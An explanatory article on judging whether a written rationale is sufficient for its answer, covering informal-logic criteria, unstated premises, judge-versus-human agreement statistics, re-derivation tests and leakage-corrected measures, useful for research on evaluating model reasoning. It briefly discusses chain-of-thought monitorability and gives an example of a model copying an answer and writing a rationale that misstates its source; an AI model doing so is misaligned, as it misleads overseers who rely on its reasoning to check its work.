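# Can a language model tell whether a written rationale is sufficient for its answer?

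## What it means for a rationale to be sufficient

A rationale is a set of written reasons for an answer. It is sufficient when a suitable reader can get from it to the answer without supplying an important premise or step. Pharmacists write rationales for doses, courts write them for rulings, and students write them in mathematics exams. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write them, sometimes as an explanation for the user and sometimes as a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Checking whether a rationale is sufficient takes time and often expertise, so researchers and developers have begun to use other language models to do it.

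Take an invented case. A patient weighs 80 kg and has poor kidney function. A doctor wants to know how much of a certain fictional drug to give, and the answer is 600 mg. Here are three rationales for that answer:

- Complete: the dose is 15 mg for each kilogram of body weight, and patients with poor kidney function get half.
- Gapped: the dose is 15 mg for each kilogram of body weight, and this patient has poor kidney function.
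- False-premise: the dose is 10 mg for each kilogram of body weight, and patients with poor kidney function get a quarter less.

With the complete rationale, a reader who can multiply gets 1,200 mg and halves it to reach 600 mg. With the gapped rationale, the same reader gets 1,200 mg and suspects that the kidneys matter, but can't tell how much. With the false-premise rationale, the reader subtracts 200 mg from 800 mg and also gets 600 mg. Both of its rules are false for this drug, but the errors happen to cancel. This rationale is unsafe for dosing a patient, but it is sufficient because a reader who believes it can reach the answer without further information.

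Sufficiency therefore depends on the question, the rationale, the background knowledge that the intended reader may bring, and the answer. For example, the complete rationale is sufficient for the answer "600 mg" but not for "600 mg twice a day".

The question has to be on the list because rationales rely on it. None of the three rationales above mentions that the patient weighs 80 kg. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) measured how much human-written rationales rely on the question. They trained one model to pick an answer from the rationale and the answer options alone, and another that also saw the question. On a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, seeing the question raised accuracy from 68.6% to 80.8%. One rationale in this kind of data reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". This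 is a fair reason for the answer "have fun" if the reader knows that the question was about people eating hamburgers with friends, but it is puzzling otherwise. On a second dataset, whose makers had asked for self-contained rationales, the gain was only about one percentage point.

### Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency

Much of the vocabulary comes from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments as people actually make them. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair's textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977) set three criteria for a good argument, which Blair restates in his chapter of Blair and Tindale's *Rigour and Reason* (2020). The premises must be acceptable, meaning worthy of acceptance. They must be relevant, meaning they have some bearing on whether the conclusion is true. And the relevant premises must be sufficient, meaning they give adequate grounds for accepting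 the conclusion.

Each criterion has a matching fault. Hitchcock (2014), in a review of *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists these faults as problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion. The false-premise rationale has a problematic premise, and the gapped rationale draws a hasty conclusion. An example of an irrelevant reason would be defending the 600 mg by pointing out that the patient is left-handed.

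A test of sufficiency has to distinguish between these faults, which is hard because a checker who knows the right dosing rules will want to fail the false-premise rationale. If the instructions asked only about sufficiency, failing it is an error, and the resulting score partly measures truth.

### A strict form and a weaker one

The rhetoric scholar Christian Kock has argued that "sufficient" either means "deductively valid", a term logicians already had, or has no clear meaning. He also objects that sufficiency is all or nothing, while the strength of real arguments comes in degrees. Blair replies to both points in the same chapter, arguing that an argument can give enough support for its conclusion without proving it, and that "enough" is an ordinary vague word. For example, a person can have more or less enough income for a mortgage. There are unclear cases in the middle and clear ones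 at either end.

Blair seems right about this. But his answer leaves two forms of sufficiency in play, and a test has to choose between them.

In the strict form, a rationale (R) is sufficient when the answer (A) follows logically from R, the facts in the question (Q) and background knowledge (B) together. That is, Q, R and B cannot all be true while A is false. This is the usual definition of deductive validity, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, with background knowledge counted among the premises.

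The complete dose rationale meets the strict standard, but only when combined with B, which includes arithmetic and the assumption that no other rule affects the dose. Readers assume without noticing that a list of rules is complete. If the manufacturer also capped every dose at 500 mg, a doctor might still describe the drug as "15 mg per kilogram, half for poor kidneys", and the answer would be wrong.

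The strict form also has loopholes. A rationale that only states the answer, such as "The dose is 600 mg", entails it. So does any rationale that contradicts itself, since in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. A usable version of the strict form must therefore also require that the premises be consistent and that they still lead to the answer after any statement of the answer is removed. A rationale has answer leakage when it states the answer or hints at it, so that a reader can copy the answer and ignore the reasons.

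In the weaker form, R is sufficient when Q, R and B together support A well enough. Blair explains that a reader who accepts the premises would be unreasonable to demand more evidence, even if more evidence is easy to imagine. One way to write this is P(A | Q, R, B) ≥ t, where t is the degree of support the situation calls for. Blair quotes the philosopher G.C. Goddu on how much t varies. A civil court requires wrongdoing to be more likely than not. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which most judges put somewhere above 80%. Scientists often ask for 95% or more before they call a result statistically significant.

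A diagnosis usually allows only the weaker form. A dose calculation applies a rule to a case, whereas a diagnosis infers a cause from its effects. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in one lung. Pneumonia would explain all of these, so the patient probably has pneumonia. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes its important role in medicine. Read as a deduction, it is a textbook fallacy (if pneumonia then cough; cough; therefore pneumonia), because other illnesses also cause coughs. No list of symptoms, however long, can rule out every other cause. The exceptions are conditions that doctors define by a measurement, so the measurement is enough to establish the diagnosis.

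Aristotle had already noticed the difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* has his examples. "He is ill, since he has fever" cannot fail if the premise is true. "This man has fever, since he breathes rapidly" can fail, because people breathe rapidly for other reasons, yet it may still be a good and informative argument. (Another of his supposedly conclusive signs, that a woman who has milk must have given birth, has not aged well. Some hormonal disorders have the same effect.)

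New information also affects the two forms differently. A strict proof remains valid whatever is added to it, but in the pneumonia case, support that looked adequate may no longer be enough once a clear chest X-ray is added. A diagnostic rationale can therefore fall short by omitting a finding that points the other way, a problem that a dose calculation cannot have. Every reason in the diagnostic rationale may be true, and a reader who sees only the rationale may be unable to tell that anything is missing.

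Kock has a better objection, about questions of what to do. In his example, a couple, Dick and Jane, agree that an armchair is comfortable and ugly. Dick wants to buy it and Jane refuses to have it in the house, and no further fact about the chair would settle their disagreement. Blair once held that two opposed arguments could not both be sufficient, but he gives up that view at least in part in his 2020 chapter. When an answer is a recommendation, the premise missing from its rationale is quite often a value. For example, a rationale for surgery may list every risk and benefit correctly and still lack a premise about how much the patient minds a long recovery.

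### Unstated premises

Almost every real rationale leaves something out. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer," which leaves out the premise that George is not very strong.

Leaving premises out of an argument is often good practice. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle advised public speakers to use few propositions, and fewer than a full syllogism needs if some of them are familiar facts. From this advice, later logicians defined the enthymeme as a syllogism with a part missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes that reading and argues that, for Aristotle, an enthymeme was well made if its premises suited the audience. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, make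 a similar point by citing the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker should not give more information than the occasion requires, which rules out stating premises that everyone accepts.

But in the political tweets that Pastor and Oostdijk collected, the unstated premise is often the doubtful one. Speakers have a motive to leave out their weakest reason. So a premise may be missing because it was too obvious to state or because it would not have withstood scrutiny, and the text looks the same in both cases.

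A definition of sufficiency can't let readers add whatever premises are missing, because every rationale would then be sufficient. As Pastor and Oostdijk mention in a footnote, any argument becomes valid if the reader adds a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". For the gapped dose rationale, the extra premise would be "if the dose is 15 mg per kilogram and an 80 kg patient has poor kidney function, then the patient gets 600 mg". A premise of the same form would also make an argument for 60 mg or 6,000 mg valid.

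A subtler version of this can happen unintentionally. Someone who already knows the answer looks at 1,200 and 600, sees that one is half the other, and concludes that poor kidney function must halve the dose. The guess is right, but it came from the answer and isn't in the rationale. A judge that silently supplies a missing premise in this way and then passes the rationale is gap-filling.

Teachers of informal logic recommend a principle of charity, under which readers interpret an argument to be as credible as possible, often by adding the weakest premise that would connect the reasons to the conclusion. This helps readers understand an opponent, but it misleads them when they are testing whether the premise was there. Language models can also add missing premises when asked. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes a system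 in which a language model proposes the missing premises, other software translates everything into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the conclusion now follows. The system writes down the added premises, so anyone can inspect them. A judge that returns only "sufficient" may have added the same premises without recording them.

We can avoid this problem by specifying what the reader already knows before looking at the answer. The gapped rationale omits the rule that poor kidney function halves the dose of this drug. A pharmacist who knows the rule easily gets to 600 mg. For the pharmacist, the rationale is an ordinary enthymeme, and stating the rule would only make it longer. A patient who doesn't know the rule gets to 1,200 mg, which is double the right dose. It is therefore correct to call the same rationale sufficient for the pharmacist and insufficient for the patient.

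A rationale's sufficiency can depend on its audience without being a matter of opinion. Govier's *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, written in 1985, defends the view that the force of an argument depends partly on what its audience knows and can follow. If only one expert can see that an argument is valid, it gives most people no reason to believe its conclusion. But Govier distinguishes what an audience accepts from what it would be rational for that audience to accept. She suggests that a good argument is one that would convince, in the long run, any audience relevantly similar to the one it addresses. So a bad rationale does not become sufficient for pharmacists because a careless pharmacist accepts it.

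A test of sufficiency needs to specify a kind of reader and describe what that reader knows. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) define coverage as a 0 to 4 score for how much of the needed reasoning a chain of thought contains, using the person who set the task as the standard. This is a sensible default, although that person's expertise is not always known.

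The reader's background knowledge must not include the specific information that the rationale is there to supply. A pharmacist who remembers both rules for the drug can answer the question without any rationale, so a blank page would count as sufficient for this pharmacist, which is technically correct but useless. This requirement is a particular problem for language models, because a large model has been trained on a great deal of pharmacology text and cannot set that knowledge aside just because someone asks it to read as a patient would.

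### Properties that are easy to confuse with sufficiency

The false-premise rationale shows that sufficiency is separate from the truth of the premises. Johnson also kept truth as a separate condition alongside the three criteria in a 2000 book, according to *Logically Defending For Publication* (2010), a study of how the textbook came about.

A sufficient rationale can still have a wrong answer. "The dose is 15 mg per kilogram and kidney function makes no difference" is sufficient for 1,200 mg, but 1,200 mg is wrong. The gapped rationale for the patient has the correct answer but inadequate reasons. If a rationale is strictly sufficient and its answer is wrong, then something in the question, the rationale or the background knowledge must be false. This doesn't follow for the weaker form of sufficiency, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong diagnosis.

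A sufficient rationale may contain unnecessary steps. The complete rationale would remain sufficient if we added "the drug comes as a white tablet". Both statements in the gapped rationale are needed, but they are still not enough for the patient.

Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the text. Emmons and colleagues score it separately from coverage, so a chain of thought in the wrong language can get the lowest mark for legibility and full marks for coverage if a translator would find all the steps there. The complete dose rationale keeps all its content when written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but few doctors could use it.

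A rationale is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. If a model copies 600 mg from an old chart and then writes out the complete rationale, the reader can derive the dose from that rationale, but it misstates where the number came from. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can currently measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. Sufficiency is easier to measure because it depends only on what is on the page and on a description of the reader.

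In much research on interpreting models, a "rationale" is a set of fragments cut from the input, and it is "sufficient" if a classifier makes nearly the same prediction from the fragments as from the full text. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) shows that such fragments can be enough for the classifier but not for a reader. The study used decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and measured how well a classifier kept its confidence when it saw only the extracts. The best extraction method scored 0.61, against 0.25 for extracts chosen at random. A legal expert then read that method's extracts for ten cases, without further context, and found that in seven of them the extracts neither supported the outcome nor sufficed to reach it. Many extracts were broken snippets, without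 verbs or subjects.

### Measuring a judge against a person

A sufficiency judge is a language model asked to decide whether a rationale is sufficient, or to score how sufficient it is on a scale. For a score, someone must also choose a threshold, the lowest score that passes. The request can also be narrower. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, uses one prompt to ask whether each step follows from what came before and another to ask whether all the needed reasoning is present.

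To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers usually compare its verdicts with those of a person. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of rationales on which the two give the same verdict. It is also the one most likely to mislead. Suppose that a judge and a human reviewer each read 100 rationales, that each passes 90 of them, and that they agree on 84. An agreement of 84% sounds respectable. Those totals leave only one way to fill in the table:

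| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The human found ten insufficient rationales and the judge caught two of them, a detection rate of 20%. The judge also flagged eight of the 90 rationales that the human considered sufficient, a false-alarm rate of about 9%. This judge is nearly useless as a safeguard against bad rationales, which can't be seen from its 84% agreement with the human.

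The figure is high because most of the rationales were fine. If the judge and the human had each passed 90 rationales at random, without reading a word, both would have passed the same rationale 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have failed it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone gives an agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

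For this judge, that is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Namazov and colleagues follow a common convention in calling values from 0.2 to 0.4 fair, so 0.11 is below the fair range.

Raw agreement can also rank a worse judge above a better one. A judge that passes every rationale agrees with the human on 90 of the 100, but it catches none of the insufficient ones and has a kappa of 0. A much better judge, which catches eight of the ten insufficient rationales and wrongly flags nine of the 90 sufficient ones, agrees with the human on only 89, though its kappa is 0.53.

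Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the share of rationales that are insufficient. If the better judge assessed 50 sufficient and 50 insufficient rationales with the same error rates as before, it would catch 40 of the insufficient ones and raise five false alarms. Raw agreement would fall to 85% and kappa would rise to 0.70, although the judge had not changed. Kappas from two studies with different shares of insufficient rationales are therefore not directly comparable. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on this share, but the detection rate is calculated only from the insufficient rationales, and a realistic sample may contain few of them. If there are ten, catching one more raises the detection rate by ten percentage points.

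All of these measures treat the human verdict as correct, but people also disagree about missing premises. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three annotators decide whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an enthymeme. The annotators' agreement was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters. Some of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the task, but Pastor and Oostdijk argue that some was genuine, because annotators had reconstructed the argument differently and more than one reconstruction was reasonable. Political tweets are a hard case, and people should disagree less about rationales with a stated answer and a specified reader. Still, a judge with a kappa of 0.5 against one annotator of those tweets would agree with that annotator about as well as another person would.

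## Testing a rationale by deriving the answer from it

The obvious way to test whether a rationale is sufficient is to give it to a suitable reader without the answer and see what answer the reader reaches. The reader only has to use the rationale, not grade it. In most of the research the reader is a language model, because one study may need thousands of attempts and people are slow.

### Tests on highlighted text

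An older version of this test applies to highlights. Suppose that a classifier labels a film review "positive" and that someone has marked the words that justify the label. In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed deleting the unmarked words and checking how far the classifier's confidence falls. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, use the same measure, which amounts to:

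sufficiency score = M(x) − M(r)

M(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to its answer when it reads the full text, and M(r) is the probability when it reads only the marked words. If the classifier is 90% confident after reading the whole review and 85% confident after reading only the marked words, the score, M(x) − M(r), is 0.05. Low scores are good, and a score of zero means that the classifier is as confident with the marked words alone as with the whole review.

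DeYoung and colleagues paired sufficiency with a measure called comprehensiveness, for which they deleted the marked words and kept the rest. A large fall in confidence then suggests that the classifier needed the marked words. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example of how the measures can disagree. A Wikipedia comment contained two insults, and the annotator marked only one. The marked insult was enough for the classifier to detect a personal attack, but deleting it made almost no difference because the other insult was still there.

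Carton and colleagues also found that an empty rationale can pass. Their classifier treated comments as harmless by default, so it labelled blank text as harmless. The annotator had marked no words in the comment "makes sense. have a good one", and this empty rationale scored 0.971 on a scale where 1 is best. They fixed this by rescaling the scores so that blank text gets zero and a rationale's score reflects only what it adds to the classifier's default guess.

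Even rationales that people highlighted carefully often scored poorly. In five of the six datasets, they scored lower with the most accurate classifier than with much simpler ones, so a low score may be due to the classifier rather than the rationale.

Kamp and colleagues computed the measure for four small language models on six datasets, then checked whether training the models to attend to the marked words improved their accuracy. Rationales with good scores were not reliably more helpful. They concluded that the score reflects the influence of the text outside the rationale. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" made a positive label more probable than the full sentence did, because the unmarked words made that label less probable. Deleting text also leaves fragments unlike anything in the model's training data, which may cause some of the change in confidence.

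### Why a written rationale needs its question

A free-text rationale isn't part of the input, so a tester can't produce it by deleting words from the input. The closest equivalent would be to show the reader only the rationale, but some rationales make little sense without the question, as the hamburger example showed. Wiegreffe and colleagues object that a reader who can't see the question is doing a different task. They cite the rationale "A woman is not a person", which could support either "contradiction" or "entailment" depending on the two sentences it explains.

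Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore show the question every time and measure what the rationale adds:

rationale quality = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question only

On commonsense questions, human-written rationales raised the accuracy of a small reader model by 19 to 21 percentage points, while rationales from other small models lowered it by 6 to 13 points. The score counts only correct answers, so a rationale that leads the reader to a wrong answer lowers it, even if the rationale is sufficient for that answer. The drop therefore doesn't show that the generated rationales were insufficient.

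### The re-derivation test

In a re-derivation test, a second reader, not told the answer, tries to reach it from the question and the rationale. A careful version has six steps:

1. Describe the reader and the background knowledge that the reader may use.
2. Remove any statement of the answer from the rationale.
3. Give the reader the question alone and record the answer.
4. In a fresh session, give the reader the question and the rationale. Allow "cannot tell" as a reply.
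5. Compare the reader's answer with the answer that the rationale is supposed to support.
6. Repeat the attempts, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

The complete and false-premise rationales both pass, as they should, when the reader can do arithmetic but knows nothing about the fictional drug from the previous section. Such a reader has no reason to object to the false rules. The gapped rationale fails, because the reader gets 1,200 mg or replies "cannot tell".

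Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Many studies compare the reader's answer with the correct answer, because benchmarks supply it, so their results don't separate whether a rationale is sufficient for its answer from whether that answer is correct.

Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem because the options can reveal a rule missing from the rationale. Suppose the options are 300, 600, 900 and 1,500 mg. A reader with the gapped rationale calculates 1,200 mg, sees that it isn't offered, and may well choose 600 mg because it is half.

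### A re-derivation test with hidden images

In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) had vision-language models write out their reasoning as they answered questions about images. They then gave each question and the reasoning to a separate language model, the judge, which saw neither the image nor the reference answer. The judge had to answer the question from the text and score from 0 to 10 how answerable it was. The researchers instructed it not to use outside knowledge or assume anything about the image that the rationale did not state.

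Hiding the image is a good design because the rationale should supply the kind of information the image holds. For example, a rationale for the answer to "How many chairs are there?" has to mention the chairs.

Sammani and colleagues used 300 random questions from each benchmark and limited rationales to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). On most benchmarks, the judge's accuracy was close to that of the model that had seen the image. The main exception was a set of visual mathematics problems, where the judge did worse with the rationales of some models. The researchers take this to mean that those models left out some of their reasoning.

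They then checked the judge against people. Five annotators each read 50 different items, 250 in all, and answered under the same conditions as the judge. The table shows how often each pair gave the same answer:

| | Reference answer | Generating model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 69.5% | 86.2% | 83.3% |
| Judge | 76.4% | 94.3% | |
| Generating model | 75.9% | | |

The 94.3% figure comes closest to measuring sufficiency because it compares the judge's answer with the answer the rationale was written to support. The 76.4% figure is lower mainly because the generating model gave the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

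The judge also seems to have followed the rationales. The generating model gave a wrong answer on 24.1% of items, and the judge disagreed with it on only 5.7% of all items. If these rates cover the same items, the judge reproduced at least three-quarters of the wrong answers. It would have been unlikely to do that if it had ignored the rationales and answered from its own knowledge.

But a judge that copied its answers from the rationales would have done the same. The protocol has no step for removing stated answers, and reasoning of this kind often ends with a line such as "so the answer is B". The 300-token limit would have cut that line from some long rationales, but not from short ones. The high agreement may therefore be due to sufficient rationales, stated answers, or a mix of the two.

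The 83.3% agreement between judge and human, which Sammani and colleagues treat as support for using the judge in place of people, is weaker evidence than it looks. If the same assumption about the items holds, the judge and the human both matched the generating model on at least 80.5% of them (94.3 + 86.2 − 100). Most of their agreement therefore comes from cases where both reached the answer that the text pointed to, possibly by copying it.

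The 83.3% also can't be compared with how often two people would agree, because each item had only one annotator. The judge would be a poor substitute for a person if two people would agree on 95% of items, but as good as one could hope for if they would agree on 80%.

The human readers reached the generating model's answer about eight points less often than the judge did. They may have been careless, or the judge may have filled gaps in the rationales, in which case the readers were right not to reach the answer.

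### Answer leakage and readers who already know

Human explanations usually leak the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, counted an explanation as leaking if a model could predict the answer from it without seeing the question. By this definition, about 85% of human explanations leaked on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% leaked on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

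A rationale can leak the answer without naming it. In the sentence task, the possible answers are "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". The explanation "Child does not imply daughter" never mentions "neutral", but the words "does not imply" give it away. The definition is also too broad for testing sufficiency, because it counts a rationale as leaking if it restates all the facts and a reader can work out the answer without the question. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a defect in an explanation, since it is natural to say what one is arguing for. But a reader's correct answer can't be credited to the reasons if the reader didn't need them.

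People who grade explanations may have the same weakness. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

The other main problem with this test is that the reader may already know the answer. The question-only baseline in step 3 shows the size of this problem. If the reader is right 98% of the time without a rationale, even a perfect rationale can raise its accuracy by only two percentage points. The tester then needs a weaker reader or questions about facts the reader can't know, such as details of invented drugs or unpublished records.

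Both faults can appear in the same test. In an invented example, a reader answers 100 questions under three conditions:

- With the question only, it gets 60% right.
- With the question and the rationale, it gets 90% right.
- With the question and the rationale minus the sentence that states the answer, it gets 65% right.

The 90% score alone makes the rationales look better than they are. The reader could already answer 60 of the questions at baseline, so the rationales added 30 points. Removing the answer sentence eliminates 25 of those points, so the remaining reasons add only five. Even that gain could be due to chance. Suppose the shortened rationales turned five wrong answers into right ones and no right answers into wrong ones. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time.

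The other 25 points may not have come from copying, because the sentence that states the answer often contains a reason as well. For example, deleting "Halving this for poor kidney function gives 600 mg" removes both the answer and the only mention of the halving rule. Rewriting it as "Halve this for poor kidney function" is better because it removes only the answer. If accuracy stays at 65% after such rewriting, copying is the likely explanation.

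Blanking out single words is risky because, as Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA*, English grammar can reveal a hidden "not". In "Aristotle ___ own a laptop", the form "own" suggests that the blank hides "did not", since the positive sentence would normally say "owned". In their early experiments, models learned to exploit clues like this.

### Statistical corrections for leakage

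Editing rationales by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to adjust the score instead. Hase and colleagues sort rationales into a leaking group and a non-leaking group. They calculate how much adding the rationale to the question improves prediction in each group, then average the two results with equal weight to get leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). "Simulatability" means how well a reader can predict a model's output, so LAS uses the model's answer rather than the correct one. In this respect, it suits sufficiency better than Wiegreffe and colleagues' score.

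The equal weighting stops a large leaking group from dominating the result, but it does not remove leakage from that group. A reader who can answer from the rationale alone will usually be right with the question added, so the gain in the leaking group mostly reflects how hard the questions were without the rationale. For example, if that group goes from 60% to 100% and the non-leaking group from 60% to 65%, LAS is 22.5 points, although the rationales that didn't leak added only five. If 97% of rationales leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%, and if all of them leak, LAS is undefined.

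Hase and colleagues tested their automatic reader by doing its task themselves on 600 items. Their judgments of leakage matched the model's fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would be perfect). The correlation for the LAS scores of single items was only 0.29, so LAS is unreliable for judging any one rationale.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, change the baseline. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", they build the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They call this a vacuous rationale, because it joins the question to the answer and gives no reason. A rationale earns credit only for what it adds to that sentence:

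REV = log P(answer | rationale and vacuous sentence) − log P(answer | vacuous sentence)

A positive score means the rationale makes the answer more probable than the vacuous sentence alone does. Rationales for wrong answers can also score above zero, which is appropriate because the score measures how well a rationale supports its answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

The weakness is that the vacuous sentence already contains the answer, so a good rationale can add little if a reader is nearly certain after reading that sentence. Jiang and colleagues also found that a "rationale" that only restated the question scored 0.436 on REV, higher than any real rationale they compared.

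The RORA method is designed to make the reader model ignore words that leak the answer. A small model first learns to guess answers from rationales alone. It is too simple to reason, so the words it relies on are probably leaks. Another model then rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same. A rationale may now contain "the answer is true" whether the answer is true or false, so the phrase no longer helps predict the answer. The reader then trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that changes between them. The RORA score is how much higher this reader's log probability for the correct answer is, on average, than that of a reader that sees only the question.

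Jiang and colleagues compared the four measures on yes-or-no questions that need several facts. One was about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The real rationale stated that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. They tested it as written and with "The answer is True" added. They also tested a sentence that only joined the question to the answer, and "The answer is True" by itself. Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows:

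| Measure | Real rationale | Real rationale plus answer | Question joined to answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA gives sensible results here. Its score for a real rationale barely changes when the answer is added, and it scores texts without reasons much lower. The rationale-quality measure scores a bare statement of the answer about three times as high as the real reasons. REV did much better on a set of multiple-choice questions, where it ranked the real rationales well above the empty ones.

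The researchers also had three people rate each of the rationales that four language models wrote for 229 questions. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did. For individual rationales, its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. The raters judged whether a rationale supported the answer and how much it added beyond the question and answer. These criteria are close to sufficiency but not the same, since a rationale can add a lot and still lack an important step.

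RORA also needs a large set of similar questions and rationales to train on, which a hospital checking one unusual dose won't have. The three conditions in the invented example are more practical for most purposes, because they require no training and anyone can read the edited rationales and see what the tester removed.

### The probability of sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding a cause would produce an effect, in cases where both were absent. He defined the probability of necessity as the chance that the effect would not have happened without the cause, in cases where both were present.

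*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) illustrates this with the whole numbers from 1 to 400. The cause is being divisible by 3 and the effect is being divisible by 6. Any number divisible by 6 would stop being so if it were not divisible by 3, so the probability of necessity is 1. The probability of sufficiency is calculated from the 267 numbers that are not divisible by 3. If they became divisible by 3 and otherwise stayed the same, only the 134 even ones would be divisible by 6, so the probability of sufficiency is 134/267, or about 0.50.

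For a rationale, the cause is showing it to the reader and the effect is reaching the answer. The definition then ignores every question that the reader could answer without help:

probability of sufficiency = P(right with the rationale | wrong without it)

In the invented example, the reader got 40 questions wrong without a rationale. If rationales never turned a right answer into a wrong one, the reader got 30 of those 40 right with the full rationales, which gives a probability of sufficiency of 0.75. With the answer sentence removed, it got five right, which gives 0.125. Counting only the questions the reader first got wrong excludes those it could already answer, but it doesn't correct for leakage. A rationale consisting only of the answer, "600 mg", would still have a probability of sufficiency close to 1.

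Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply Pearl's definitions to chains of thought. Their formal definition of sufficiency includes the condition that the model was wrong without the chain, but their estimate omits this condition. They count a chain as sufficient if the model reaches the correct answer with it, and as insufficient otherwise. The omission wouldn't matter if the chain guaranteed the correct answer, but one successful run can't establish that, and the model might have succeeded without the chain.

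One method uses sampling to estimate whether each step in a sufficient chain is necessary. It removes a step and everything after it, then has a model write several replacements that avoid the original content. Another model checks whether each new chain is sound. If three out of ten replacements succeed, the step scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The method drops steps that score below a set threshold.

On grade-school mathematics problems, one version of the method cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, the same version cut the average length only from 531 to 523 tokens. The accuracy gains call for some caution because the procedure uses the correct answer when it selects and edits chains.

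A fairer test is whether the shortened chains help with new questions. Using them as worked examples in a prompt, instead of ordinary examples, raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems from 93.2% to 96.2%. It lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy on the same set from 84.0% to 81.2%.

A step can get a low necessity score because it was padding or because the model could work it out for itself, and the procedure doesn't distinguish between these cases. For example, a large model may need only two of the eight steps in a grade-school problem, so the shortened chain is sufficient for the model, but a child learning to solve the problem may need several of the steps that were removed.

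## Asking a model for a verdict on the whole rationale

A re-derivation test takes several attempts for each rationale, and someone has to remove the answer first. It is quicker to give a language model the question, the rationale and the answer and ask whether the rationale is sufficient. The model replies with yes, no or a score, and it can also name what is missing. But it can answer "sufficient" without working through the reasons. It could therefore miss the gap in the dose rationale, which a reader exposes by doing the multiplication and getting 1,200 mg.

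### Grading arguments in student essays

*Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2017) applied an early version of this method to student essays, treating each of 1,029 paragraphs from 402 essays as one argument. Annotators called an argument sufficient if its premises gave enough evidence to accept or reject its claim, which is the weaker form of sufficiency. In one insufficient paragraph, the student claimed that tourism harms natural habitats but cited only one case, the damage to the Great Barrier Reef. Annotators judged about a third of the arguments insufficient.

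Three annotators labelled the same 433 arguments. On average, two of them agreed on 91% of the arguments, with a kappa of 0.77. Many disagreements came from small words. For instance, a single example is enough to show that television "can" harm communication skills, but annotators tended to overlook the "can" and label the argument insufficient. They also seemed more willing to pass long arguments than short ones.

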